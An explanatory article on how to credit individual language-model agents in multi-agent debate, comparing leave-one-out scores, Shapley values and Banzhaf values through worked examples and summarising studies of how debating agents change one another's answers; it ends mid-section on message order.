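# Shapley Values and Leave-One-Out Scores for Crediting Agents in Multi-Agent AI Debate

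## What does it mean to credit one agent for a debate's answer?

In multi-agent debate, several language models, called agents, answer a question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote on a single answer. The agents may be copies of the same model. People who run these teams want to know which agents deserve credit for the results, and most attempts to assign it use one of two rules. The leave-one-out score compares the full team's result with the result of the team minus one agent. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages what an agent adds over every group it could have joined. Both rules depend on knowing how well the team would do without some of its members, which is hard to establish in a debate.

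### How a debate runs

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues described an early version of the procedure that later work has largely kept. One of their examples is a school arithmetic problem. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? (140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so 595 gems.)

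Each agent first answers alone. In the published example, one agent set up the algebra wrongly, resorted to trial and error, and got 225. Another calculated the answer directly and got 595. A script then copies each agent's full reply into the other agents' prompts and requests an updated answer. After reading the correct solution, the agent that had answered 225 adopted its figure of 140 rubies but subtracted 35 a second time when counting the emeralds, which gave 560. After another round of reading, it answered 595.

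The last step turns several final answers into one. Du and colleagues relied on the agents converging, which they nearly always did, and used majority voting among independent answers only as a baseline. Other debates end with a vote, as in Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) also describes votes weighted by each agent's stated confidence. In the standard form, agents first answer separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own for one or more rounds, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

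An agent can help through the vote it casts or through the messages it sends, and the evidence conflicts on how much each matters. Du and colleagues gave 100 arithmetic problems to gpt-3.5-turbo, a model since superseded. A single agent got 67% right, a majority vote among agents that never communicated got 69%, and three agents debating for two rounds got 82%, so nearly all of the gain came from agents reading each other's messages. *Debate or Vote* (2025) reaches roughly the opposite conclusion. In its theoretical model, discussion leaves an agent's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged from round to round, so most of the gain comes from voting.

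### Coalitions and the two scores

A coalition is any subset of the agents, including the full team and the empty set. The value function v assigns each coalition S a score, v(S). *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines v(S) as the coalition's expected score over a distribution of tasks and the randomness in the models' outputs. For a single question scored right or wrong, this is the probability that the coalition gets it right. The marginal contribution of agent i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S with i) − v(S), the change in score when i joins.

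Take an invented team of three agents, A, B and C, with these accuracies on some set of questions:

| Coalition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| nobody | 0 |
| A | 40 |
| B | 70 |
| C | 70 |
| A and B | 75 |
| A and C | 75 |
| B and C | 80 |
| A, B and C | 82 |

Agent A adds 40 points when it works alone, 5 when it joins either B or C, and 2 when it joins both. None of these is A's "true" contribution. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that one fixed number per agent can add up to the right total for every coalition only if the agents never interact, meaning that what an agent adds never depends on who else is present. These agents do interact, since adding A to an agent that scores 70 alone gives 75 rather than 110, so any single score for A loses information about how its contribution varies with the other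 agents present.

Leave-one-out keeps one entry from the list, the contribution to everyone else. Writing N for the full team:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Agent A scores 82 − 80 = 2 points, and B and C score 82 − 75 = 7 each.

The Shapley value uses the whole list. Imagine assembling the team one agent at a time, in every possible order, and noting what agent i adds at the moment it arrives. The Shapley value is the average of those amounts. For a team of n agents, with |S| for the number of agents in S:

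φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the agents ahead of i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those behind, and n! orders in all. Three agents have six orders. A arrives first in two of them (adding 40 points each time), second in two (adding 5) and last in two (adding 2), so its Shapley value is 94/6, or about 15.7 points. B and C each get about 33.2 points.

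Both rules rank A last, but the scores differ greatly in size. A's Shapley value mostly reflects how A does alone. That may not matter to someone already running a team of three, but it probably should matter to someone still deciding which agents to use. Lu and colleagues write both scores as a weighted sum of marginal contributions. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on a single comparison, while the Shapley value spreads it over all of them.

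### Where the rules come from

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the value in 1953. *A value for n-person games* argues that players should be able to judge what the prospect of playing a game is worth to them, which the theory of the time did not let them do for games where coalitions matter. Shapley stated three axioms and showed that exactly one value satisfies them. The paper also assumes, following earlier game theory, that a list of what each coalition can win describes the game well enough.

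Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives the random-order definition and an example that compares the Shapley value with a measure much like leave-one-out. A landlord owns a cornfield and peasants supply the labour. Under pure competition, each peasant earns what one more labourer adds at full production, which is the peasant's leave-one-out score. Shapley noted that this wage can be higher or lower than the Shapley value. As an invented illustration, suppose there are two peasants. If one can raise a crop worth 9 and the two together a crop worth 10, each peasant's wage is 1 and each one's Shapley value is about 1.8. If one can raise only 2 and the two together 10, the wage is 8 and the Shapley value is 3.

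Leave-one-out has its own history in statistics. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted to know which data points a fitted regression depended on, and measured how far the estimates moved on deleting each point in turn. In a set of American economic data for 1947 to 1962, the year with the largest standardised error was 1956, but deleting 1951 moved the estimates most. A point can stick out without mattering much to the result. Cook also showed that the extra regressions are unnecessary, because algebra gives the effect of each deletion from the full fit. Nobody has an exact formula of that kind for a conversation between language models. (The name has another common use in machine learning, as *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) points out: testing a model on an example held back from training.)

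Ghorbani and Zou (2019) compared the two rules for data valuation, the problem of estimating what each training example is worth. In *What is your data worth?*, they treated each source of training data as a player and the trained model's performance as v, and argued for Shapley's formula over leave-one-out on grounds of fairness. They added that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data, so it is not universal. An agent's score likewise depends on the questions, the scoring and the teammates.

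### Being right, being chosen and changing the answer

People use "credit" to mean at least three things: that the agent was right, that the team adopted its answer, or that the agent changed how well the team did. In a debate, the team adopts an agent's answer when that agent's final answer matches the winner of the vote. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both measure the third kind of credit, not how good an agent is on its own.

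Ben-Gal and Tong give an example of how much these can differ. Two agents answer a question without seeing each other's work. A router, which picks one answer to use, takes agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's 20% of the time. If agent 1 were removed, the router would always take agent 2's answer.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Chance that the router picks agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
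| right | right | 80% | 0 |
| right | wrong | 80% | +0.8 |
| wrong | right | 80% | −0.8 |

When both agents are right, agent 1's answer is usually selected, but the team would have done just as well without agent 1. A rule that rewards selection would still credit agent 1 for those wins, even though its answer only displaced an equally good one.

The opposite case, an agent that is wrong but still helps, seems to appear in Du and colleagues' experiments. They had ChatGPT debate Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, about how long a 200 GB download takes if it runs at 2 GB a minute, stops at 40% for a 20-minute restart, and then has to begin again. The right answer is 160 minutes. ChatGPT first said 120 and Bard said 100, but Bard's reply correctly noted that a full download takes 100 minutes. In the next round, ChatGPT cited the other agent's calculations, used that figure, and got 160. Bard's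 reply seems to be the reason the team reached the right answer, even though Bard's own answer was wrong.

The transcript only suggests that Bard's message led to the correction. ChatGPT might have caught its own mistake on a second look. Du and colleagues tested second looks separately on 100 school maths problems, where a single agent that reviewed its own answer scored 75%, against 77% for one that did not. That makes a spontaneous correction less likely, but an average over 100 problems is weak evidence about this one. Settling the question would require running the same problem again without Bard's message.

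How credit is defined matters in practice when rewards depend on it. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) applies three scoring rules to a single run of a multi-agent system in which two members submitted the same true finding and another submitted only wrong claims. Under a reward for individual success, both finders receive the full reward for the same discovery. Under a shared team reward, the member with only wrong claims receives as much as everyone else. Shapley credit splits the reward for the finding between the two members who made it and penalizes each member for its own wrong claims.

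### What people want the scores for

One use of credit is to diagnose problems in the team. Cui and colleagues want to find agents that lag behind, so developers can improve them, and agents that do harm, so developers can neutralise them. A system can also use credit to give more weight to agents with a good record and drop those that contribute too little to justify their cost. A third use is training. When an agent learns from the team's reward alone, its teammates' good and bad luck affects what it learns, and Ben-Gal and Tong use contribution scores to reduce that noise.

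### Where the value function comes from

All of this takes v as given, but someone has to produce it. If agents work separately and then vote, this is mostly a matter of removing one agent's answer and recounting. Debate has no equally obvious procedure. Ben-Gal and Tong call the experiment that supplies a coalition's score an "evaluation rule", and they treat the choice of rule as a modelling decision. Their uniqueness result for marginal contributions holds only after that choice is made. Lu and colleagues similarly define an agent's score relative to a particular way of intervening on that agent.

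Shapley used v(S) to mean the amount a coalition S could guarantee itself whatever the other players did. This fits the cornfield example, where a peasant who leaves takes their labour with them. But by the end of a debate, an agent's reasoning is already in the other agents' prompts, so removing its answer does not undo any effect it had on theirs.

In the treasure chest example, suppose the team has only the two agents described, one that began with 225 and one that had 595 from the start. The second agent's leave-one-out score depends on how it is removed. If we keep the finished debate and delete only the second agent's final answer, the first agent still answers 595 because it has read the solution. Then v is 1 for the first agent alone, and the second agent's score is 0. Cui and colleagues instead define leave-one-out for debates as rerunning the debate from the beginning without the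 agent. If the first agent then stays at 225, v is 0 and the second agent's score is 1. The same formula can therefore give the agent that solved the problem either none of the credit or all of it. The Shapley value uses the same v, so averaging over more coalitions does not remove the ambiguity.

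## What do the Shapley axioms guarantee, and which does leave-one-out give up?

Even after v assigns a score to every coalition, there are infinitely many ways to turn those scores into one number per agent. An axiom narrows the choice by requiring a rule to have some property for every possible v. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four Shapley axioms. Leave-one-out satisfies three of them but fails efficiency, which requires the agents' scores to add up to the team's result.

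### The four axioms

φ(i, v) denotes the score that a rule gives agent i under the value function v. The list below follows *1-convex extensions of incomplete cooperative games and the average value* (2021), except that it states efficiency in the slightly more general form used in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026).

- Efficiency: the sum of φ(i, v) over all agents equals v(N) − v(∅). The scores share out exactly what the full team achieves beyond having no team.
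- Symmetry: if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither, then φ(i, v) = φ(j, v). Interchangeable agents get the same score.
- Null player: if v(S with i) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φ(i, v) = 0. An agent that never changes any result gets nothing.
- Additivity: φ(i, v + w) = φ(i, v) + φ(i, w). Scores from two value functions add up.

Additivity is the least obvious of these, but it suits benchmarks well. Let v be the number of maths questions a coalition gets right and w the number of history questions. Additivity means that an agent's score on the combined test is its maths score plus its history score, so it makes no difference whether someone computes credit question by question or all at once. (This only helps if the result itself adds up over questions. Whether a team passes an 80% threshold does not.)

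Shapley's own list had only three axioms because one of them implies both efficiency and the null-player property. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* states that axiom as a requirement that if only the members of some coalition T ever affect the result, their scores must add up to v(T). Taking T to be the full team gives efficiency. If agent i is a null player, T can also be everyone except i, and the two totals are equal, so i's score must be 0.

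*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) sets the empty coalition's score, v(∅), to 0 and notes that this loses nothing because subtracting v(∅) from every coalition's score leaves all marginal contributions unchanged. That argument depends on shifting all the scores together, so it does not justify calling the empty team's score 0 when a random guess among four options would score 25%. In the earlier example of agents A, B and C, changing only v(∅) from 0 to 25 would lower every agent's Shapley value by 8.3 points, because each agent arrives first in a third of the orders. Their leave-one-out scores would not change.

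### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The uniqueness proof breaks every game into multiples of simple ones called unanimity games. The unanimity game for a group R assigns 1 to any coalition that contains all of R and 0 to any other. When this game is multiplied by a number c, agents outside R are null players, so they get 0. The members of R are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, which add up to c by efficiency. Each member therefore gets c divided by the size of R.

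Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of such games, with exactly one possible coefficient for each group. *Symmetries of Quasi-Values* (2012) traces this decomposition to Shapley's original paper. A group's coefficient is its score minus the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it. For the team of A, B and C:

| Group | Coefficient | Share per member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 |
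| B | 70 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 70 |
| A and B | 75 − 40 − 70 = −35 | −17.5 |
| A and C | 75 − 40 − 70 = −35 | −17.5 |
| B and C | 80 − 70 − 70 = −60 | −30 |
| A, B and C | 82 − 50 = 32 | 10.7 |

The pairs have negative coefficients because the agents overlap. B and C each get 70% right alone but only 80% together. By additivity, an agent's score is the sum of its shares, so A gets 40 − 17.5 − 17.5 + 10.7 = 15.7, which matches the average over joining orders. The axioms determine every step of this argument, so no other rule can satisfy all four. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents and splits each jointly supported piece of the output equally among the agents needed to support it.

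None of the axioms follows from the others, and many simple rules satisfy most of them. For example, crediting each agent with what it adds in the fixed order A, B, C gives scores of 40, 35 and 7. This rule is efficient and additive and gives null players nothing, but it violates symmetry because B and C are interchangeable and get very different scores. Splitting the 82 points equally would satisfy symmetry, but it would also give credit to an agent that never changed an answer.

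### Monotonicity instead of additivity

Anyone who doubts that fairness requires additivity can derive the Shapley value without it. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with strong monotonicity, which requires that agent i score at least as high under v as under w if it adds at least as much to every coalition under v as it does under w. An upgrade that makes an agent more useful to every coalition can therefore never lower its score. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule that satisfies strong monotonicity.

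Strong monotonicity implies that an agent's score depends only on its own marginal contributions, because if those are the same in two games, neither score can be lower than the other. Strong monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency together imply the null-player axiom. In a game where every coalition scores 0, symmetry and efficiency give every agent 0. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as it would in that game, so it also gets 0.

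Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, uses a three-player example to show how this determines player 2's score in game v.

| Coalition | v | w | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one player | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| all three | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Pintér builds w so that player 2 adds exactly what it adds in v (0 alone, 3 to player 1, 2 to player 3, 2 to both), but players 1 and 2 are interchangeable. In z, player 3 adds what it adds in w, and all three players are interchangeable. The players in z share 3 equally, so player 3 gets 1 there and therefore also in w. That leaves 3 in w for players 1 and 2, or 1.5 each. Player 2 therefore also gets 1.5 in v, which is its Shapley value.

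Young's 1982 proof covers superadditive games, in which two non-overlapping groups together always score at least the sum of their separate scores. Accuracy is not superadditive, as B and C show, but the theorem holds without this restriction. Young published the result for games in general in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), and Pintér gives a different proof of that version. Young also recommended the monotonicity argument for settings where the game keeps changing, as it does when developers regularly swap in newer models.

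### Testing leave-one-out

Leave-one-out satisfies most of these axioms. If i and j are interchangeable, the team without i scores the same as the team without j, so i and j get the same score. A null player adds nothing to the rest of the team, so it gets 0. The formula subtracts one value of v from another, so it is additive. Because the leave-one-out score is one of the agent's marginal contributions, it cannot fall when all of them rise or stay the same.

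The axiom that leave-one-out gives up is efficiency. The leave-one-out scores of A, B and C are 2, 7 and 7, which total 16, while the team scores 82. The totals differ because the Shapley value splits each group's coefficient from the uniqueness proof among the group's members, while leave-one-out gives every member the whole coefficient. A's score is therefore 40 − 35 − 35 + 32 = 2, and B and C each receive the full −60 for their overlap. Overlap between agents tends to pull the total below the team's result, while dependence between agents tends to push it above.

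Scaling the leave-one-out scores until they add up to 82 gives A 10.25 points and B and C 35.9 each, but the uniqueness theorems imply that the scaled rule must violate another axiom. Suppose C alone scored 72 instead of 70, and A and C together scored 77 instead of 75. A still adds the same amount to every coalition, but its score rises to 11.7 because B's leave-one-out score drops from 7 to 5, which increases the scaling factor. The scaled rule is therefore no longer strongly monotonic, and it is no longer additive either. It is also undefined when all the leave-one-out scores are 0.

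How much the loss of efficiency matters depends on how the scores are used. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, considered the axiom natural for dividing something fairly but not for describing a player's prospects in a given role. *Beta Shapley* (2021) makes a similar case for machine learning, where many rules without efficiency identify bad training data as well as the Shapley value does. Doubling every Shapley value breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking intact, so there is good reason not to insist on efficiency when only the order matters. This does little to justify leave-one-out, which differs from the Shapley value by more than a scale factor.

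### The Banzhaf value

Dropping the efficiency axiom leaves a family of rules that Dubey, Neyman and Weber call semivalues. A semivalue must satisfy linearity (additivity plus scaling) and symmetry. It must also give no player a negative score in a game where adding players never lowers a group's value, and give each player its solo score in a game without interaction. The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue.

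Dubey and colleagues also proved that every semivalue has the same basic form. Let each of the other agents be present independently with probability t, and take the expected marginal contribution of agent i to whoever turns up. For agent A in the example, this is

40(1 − t)² + 10t(1 − t) + 2t²

Setting t = 1 means that everyone else is certainly there, which gives the leave-one-out score of 2. Averaging evenly over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value of 15.7. Setting t = ½, a coin flip for each teammate, gives 13. This is the Banzhaf value, the plain average of an agent's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other agents:

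β(i) = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ × Σ (v(S with i) − v(S))

The Banzhaf value uses every coalition, as the Shapley value does, but fails efficiency, as leave-one-out does. In the example, B and C get 30.5 each, so the total is 74 rather than 82. All three rules are alike on the other axioms.

With three agents, the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf hardly matters. Under both, the gap between two agents is half the gap in their solo scores plus half the gap in their scores when paired with the third agent. For A and B, that is 15 + 2.5 = 17.5 points. The Shapley value adds to each agent's Banzhaf value an equal share of the 8 points missing from the Banzhaf total, so the two rankings are always the same. Under leave-one-out, solo scores don't count, and the gap between A and B is the full 5-point gap in their paired scores.

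In larger groups, the argument for the Banzhaf value is that it tolerates noise better. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) measures how much error in the coalition scores a rule can tolerate before it might swap two players whom the true scores clearly separate, and proves that the Banzhaf value tolerates the most of any semivalue. By the paper's formulas, with ten players the Shapley value tolerates about 5.8 times as much error as leave-one-out, and the Banzhaf value 16 times as much. With three players, Shapley and Banzhaf tie at 1.4 times. These are worst-case guarantees, but the difference was also large in experiments. When Wang and Jia valued training images repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the average rank correlation between runs was about 0.86 for Banzhaf, 0.04 for Shapley and essentially zero for leave-one-out. Those experiments involved many more players than a typical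 debate has agents, so Banzhaf's advantage in a debate is probably much smaller.

### Three votes without any conversation

Simple votes show what each credit rule rewards. Three agents answer one question without seeing each other's answers. A coalition scores 1 if most of its votes are right, ½ if they are tied, and 0 if most are wrong or nobody votes. The last team in the table uses a different voting rule, under which the system returns an answer only when two votes match. Two right agents then succeed together, but neither can produce an answer alone.

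| Team | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right agents | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Two right agents, one wrong | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 7/12, 7/12, −1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/4 |
| Two agents who succeed only together | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

All three teams score 1. Their leave-one-out totals are 0, 1 and 2.

With three right agents, any one can leave and the other two still win, so every leave-one-out score is 0. The agents are redundant because they supply the same useful content. None of them is a null player, though, since each would score 1 alone. A leave-one-out score of 0 means that the team can drop that agent if the other two stay, not that it can drop all three. Under the Shapley value, the first agent to arrive in each order earns the whole point, and each agent arrives first in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.

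The team with a wrong agent has two right agents, A and B, and one wrong agent, C. If C arrives first, the score stays at 0. If C arrives last, A and B outvote it and the score doesn't change. If C arrives second, it turns a certain win into a tie, which lowers the score by ½. That happens in two of the six orders, so C's Shapley value is −1/6. A adds 1 in each of the two orders where it arrives first, 0 when it arrives second after B, ½ when it arrives second after C, and ½ in each of the two orders where it arrives last. These add up to 3½ over the six orders, so A's Shapley value is 7/12.

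Leave-one-out gives C a score of 0, which is accurate for this team because removing C would not change the result. If A and B were a team of two, each would be redundant and score 0. Adding C, which is wrong, raises both of their leave-one-out scores to ½, even though their answers are no better than before, because the team now needs both right votes to be sure of winning. Their Shapley values also rise, but only from ½ to 7/12.

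In the team whose two agents succeed only together, both are essential, meaning that any coalition missing either one scores 0. Removing either one lowers the team's score from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out credits each with the full point. In *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the general version of this game to show why a fair division cannot give every player their marginal contribution to the full group, because each would be owed everything. With five essential agents, the leave-one-out scores would total 5. The Shapley value would give each agent 1/5, and the Banzhaf value would give each 1/16.

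An agent's Banzhaf score doesn't always lie between its leave-one-out score and its Shapley value. In these teams, the wrong agent's Banzhaf score is −1/4, which is lower than both.

### What no single score can do

Efficiency concerns only the full team's total. Scores that also gave the right total for every smaller team would be more useful, since a developer could then predict the effect of any change by adding up a few numbers. Ben-Gal and Tong call this property totality. It requires one number Δ(i) per agent such that, for every coalition S, its members' numbers add up to v(S).

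Their Proposition 2 is the result mentioned earlier, that such numbers exist only if agents never interact. A coalition can consist of a single agent, so Δ(i) has to equal what agent i scores alone. Every larger coalition must then score the sum of its members' solo scores. For A, B and C, that would mean an accuracy of 180%. In the team of two essential agents, the two numbers would have to add up to both 0 and 1.

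Formally, agents never interact if

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) = v(S with j) − v(S)

for every pair of agents and every coalition S without them. If this condition holds, the score of any coalition follows from the scores of smaller ones, and repeating this step leads all the way down to single agents. So the scores simply add up.

An efficient rule such as the Shapley value assigns credits that add up to the full team's total, but for every smaller team, the members' credits can still add up to something far from that team's score. The Shapley values of A and B add up to 48.8 points, but A and B together score 75. Their leave-one-out scores add up to 9.

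Scores that depend on who else is present avoid the problem. Suppose an agent's contribution can vary with the set of teammates already present, and the contributions must add up to the coalition's score in whatever order its members join. Ben-Gal and Tong's Proposition 3 shows that only the marginal contributions satisfy this. There are 12 of them for a team of three and 5,120 for a team of ten, so a summary is useful. If agents never interact, an agent's marginal contributions are all identical, and leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf all give its solo score. The choice of rule therefore matters only when agents interact, and a majority vote creates a lot of interaction even before agents read each other's messages.

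All these results take the choice of v as given. In the two-agent treasure chest debate, deleting final votes makes the agents interchangeable, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. If removing an agent instead means rerunning the debate, and the agent that began with 225 stays at 225 without its teammate, that agent is a null player and its teammate gets the full point. The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms in both cases, so the axioms give no reason to prefer either way of removing an agent.

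## How much do debating agents change one another's answers?

How an agent is removed affects its credit only if agents influence one another's answers, as they did in the treasure chest debate. In teams of identical models, agents that start out disagreeing often switch answers because of what they read. The helpful and harmful switches nearly cancel out, so discussion usually adds little to average accuracy despite this influence.

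### Voting with and without discussion

*Debate or Vote* separates the effects of voting and discussion by comparing a majority vote on five agents' independent answers with a vote taken after two, three or five rounds of debate. The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B, two small open models, and were tested on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy, and its debate figures are for the best of nine set-ups for each model.

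| Model | Single agent (%) | Best debate (%) | Vote without discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Voting alone improves on a single agent by more than debate does. With Llama, a vote beats a single agent by 10.4 points and the best debate beats it by 7.9, so discussion reduced the gain from voting by at least 2.5 points.

For Qwen, though, voting's lead comes entirely from 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the best debate 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, the two scored about the same, at 73.2% and 73.4%. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, a vote and a one-round debate never differed by more than one percentage point.

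This seems to contradict Du and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where nearly all the gain came from discussion. The way the scoring program finds each agent's answer may partly explain the difference. When *Debate or Vote* applied Du and colleagues' extraction method to school maths problems, the vote scored 67.0% and the debate 75.3%. When agents had to write their final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and the debate 88.7%. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debate making replies easier for a program to read.

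### Why average accuracy can stay level

*Debate or Vote* explains its results with a simple model of belief. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and it picks an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each is right 60% of the time, so on average three of the five answers are right. Adding the five answers to an agent's weights then gives 6 and 4, so its chance of being right is still 60%. A quantity like this is a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its current value, whatever has happened so far.

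Beliefs can still change a lot in a particular debate. Each agent's chance of being right rises to 80% if all five happen to be right in the first round, and falls to 30% if all five are wrong. The theorem rules out an average gain from discussion but allows agents to influence one another, so it doesn't show that they deserve credit only for their votes.

Discussion can make the vote less accurate in this model. In the example, a majority of five independent agents is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have updated on the same set of answers, so their errors now tend to coincide. The majority is then right only 66.7% of the time.

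The theorem assumes that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of itself and the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read each other, but it can fail if agents read only their neighbours in a line or ring, or if the team mixes different models. The updating rule also counts answers without weighing the reasoning behind them, so an answer adds 1 whether it came from a careful proof or a lucky guess.

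Several later papers drop that last simplification. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), agents also critique what they read, and expected accuracy rises if training makes those critiques favour the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets a similar result from agents' confidence, provided it is higher when they are right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a theory in which one response that strongly fits the right answer raises expected accuracy in the next round. These theories all need agents to respond more to right answers than to wrong ones. Whether real models do that is an empirical question. (The original theorem also assumes a fixed list of possible answers, so, as *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out, it need not apply to creative writing.)

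In *Debate or Vote*'s experiments, individual agents' accuracy stayed roughly level on most benchmarks, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic over five rounds. Freezing each agent's answer as soon as it matched the answer key raised average accuracy in five-round debates from 70.8% to 82.9%. Agents probably abandon many right answers in ordinary debates, although some of this gain may have come from giving agents that were still wrong several chances to find the right answer and keep it.

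### Changes that would have happened anyway

An agent that changes its answer during a debate may not have been persuaded, because models often give a different answer when asked a second time. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to measure how much this matters. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. For 1,040 of these, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions:

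- Self-reflection: the agent reconsidered its answer without any information about the others.
- Answers only: the agent saw which answers the others had chosen.
- Full reasoning: the agent also saw the others' explanations.

Each condition started from the agent's original answer, so the 5,200 pairs of agent and question fall into separate groups.

| What the agent did | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
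| Changed its answer under self-reflection (instability) | 37.0 |
| Kept it under self-reflection, but adopted another agent's answer after seeing answers only (conformity) | 18.5 |
| Kept it in both of those conditions, but adopted another agent's answer after reading the reasoning | 9.4 |
| Never changed | 32.4 |
| Other patterns | 2.8 |

Self-reflection is the control condition, and changes that occur under it are called instability. Hao and colleagues report a conformity rate of 29.3%, calculated over the 3,277 pairs that stayed the same under self-reflection.

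A single self-reflection is a noisy control. On another benchmark, three identical calls to GPT-4o with no information about other agents gave different answers in 22.4% of pairwise comparisons, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Some apparent conformity may therefore be chance. Instability varied between models, from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. Qwen3-Plus was steadier when it saw the other agents' answers, changing 47.8% of its own.

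Of the 960 cases of conformity, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Among the 487 agents that changed their answers only after reading the reasoning, new errors outnumbered corrections by 166 to 146. The team's majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions both after self-reflection and after full reasoning. However, after full reasoning the team was right on 107 questions that it had got wrong after self-reflection, and wrong on 107 that it had got right. Some of those reversals are presumably due to chance, but the agents could easily have influenced one another a lot without changing the team's overall accuracy.

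Hao and colleagues also tested how many right answers it takes to correct an agent. In 250 cases where an agent had started wrong and kept its answer after self-reflection, they showed it answers attributed to four other agents. The agent ended up right in 5.6% of cases when none of the four answers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. The first right answer added about 8 percentage points, the second 47 and the third 28. The value of an agent's message therefore depends heavily on whether other agents agree with it, even before any votes are counted.

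### How quickly agents switch, and how often

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied when debating agents settle on an answer. They ran three-agent debates with copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B on questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety. In one test, they made agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed without reading anyone else's messages. In many cases, the explanation an agent writes afterwards is therefore poor evidence of why it changed its answer.

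Batra and colleagues estimate that after repeated rounds of the same debates, three agents provide roughly as much independent evidence as one voter. Debate improved on the initial vote by about one percentage point in two models and by less in the third, but unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after independent reflection.

When agents change their answers, they mostly move toward the majority. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models judged the same cases and then saw one another's verdicts. Of the 270 changes models made after seeing a clear majority, 96.3% went toward it. A second look without seeing the other verdicts was enough to produce most of this switching, so the other verdicts mainly determined which way models moved.

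Estimates of how often agents switch answers depend on which cases researchers count, because switching can be rare overall but common in the cases where it could change the result. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) compares each agent's answer with its previous one in two-member debates and finds a switch in only 4.1% to 5.2% of comparisons. *SLMJury* (2026) looks at cases where three Qwen3-4B agents, acting as judges, initially disagreed, and finds that in 35% to 40% of them, wrong arguments from the other agents swayed the one that had been right.

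### The order of messages

Influence also depends on where a message appears. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on logic puzzles, geometric shapes and competition maths. Ten agents answered separately, then read all the answers and revised once. In the Truth Last condition, the researchers used the answer key to put the correct answers at the end of the list.

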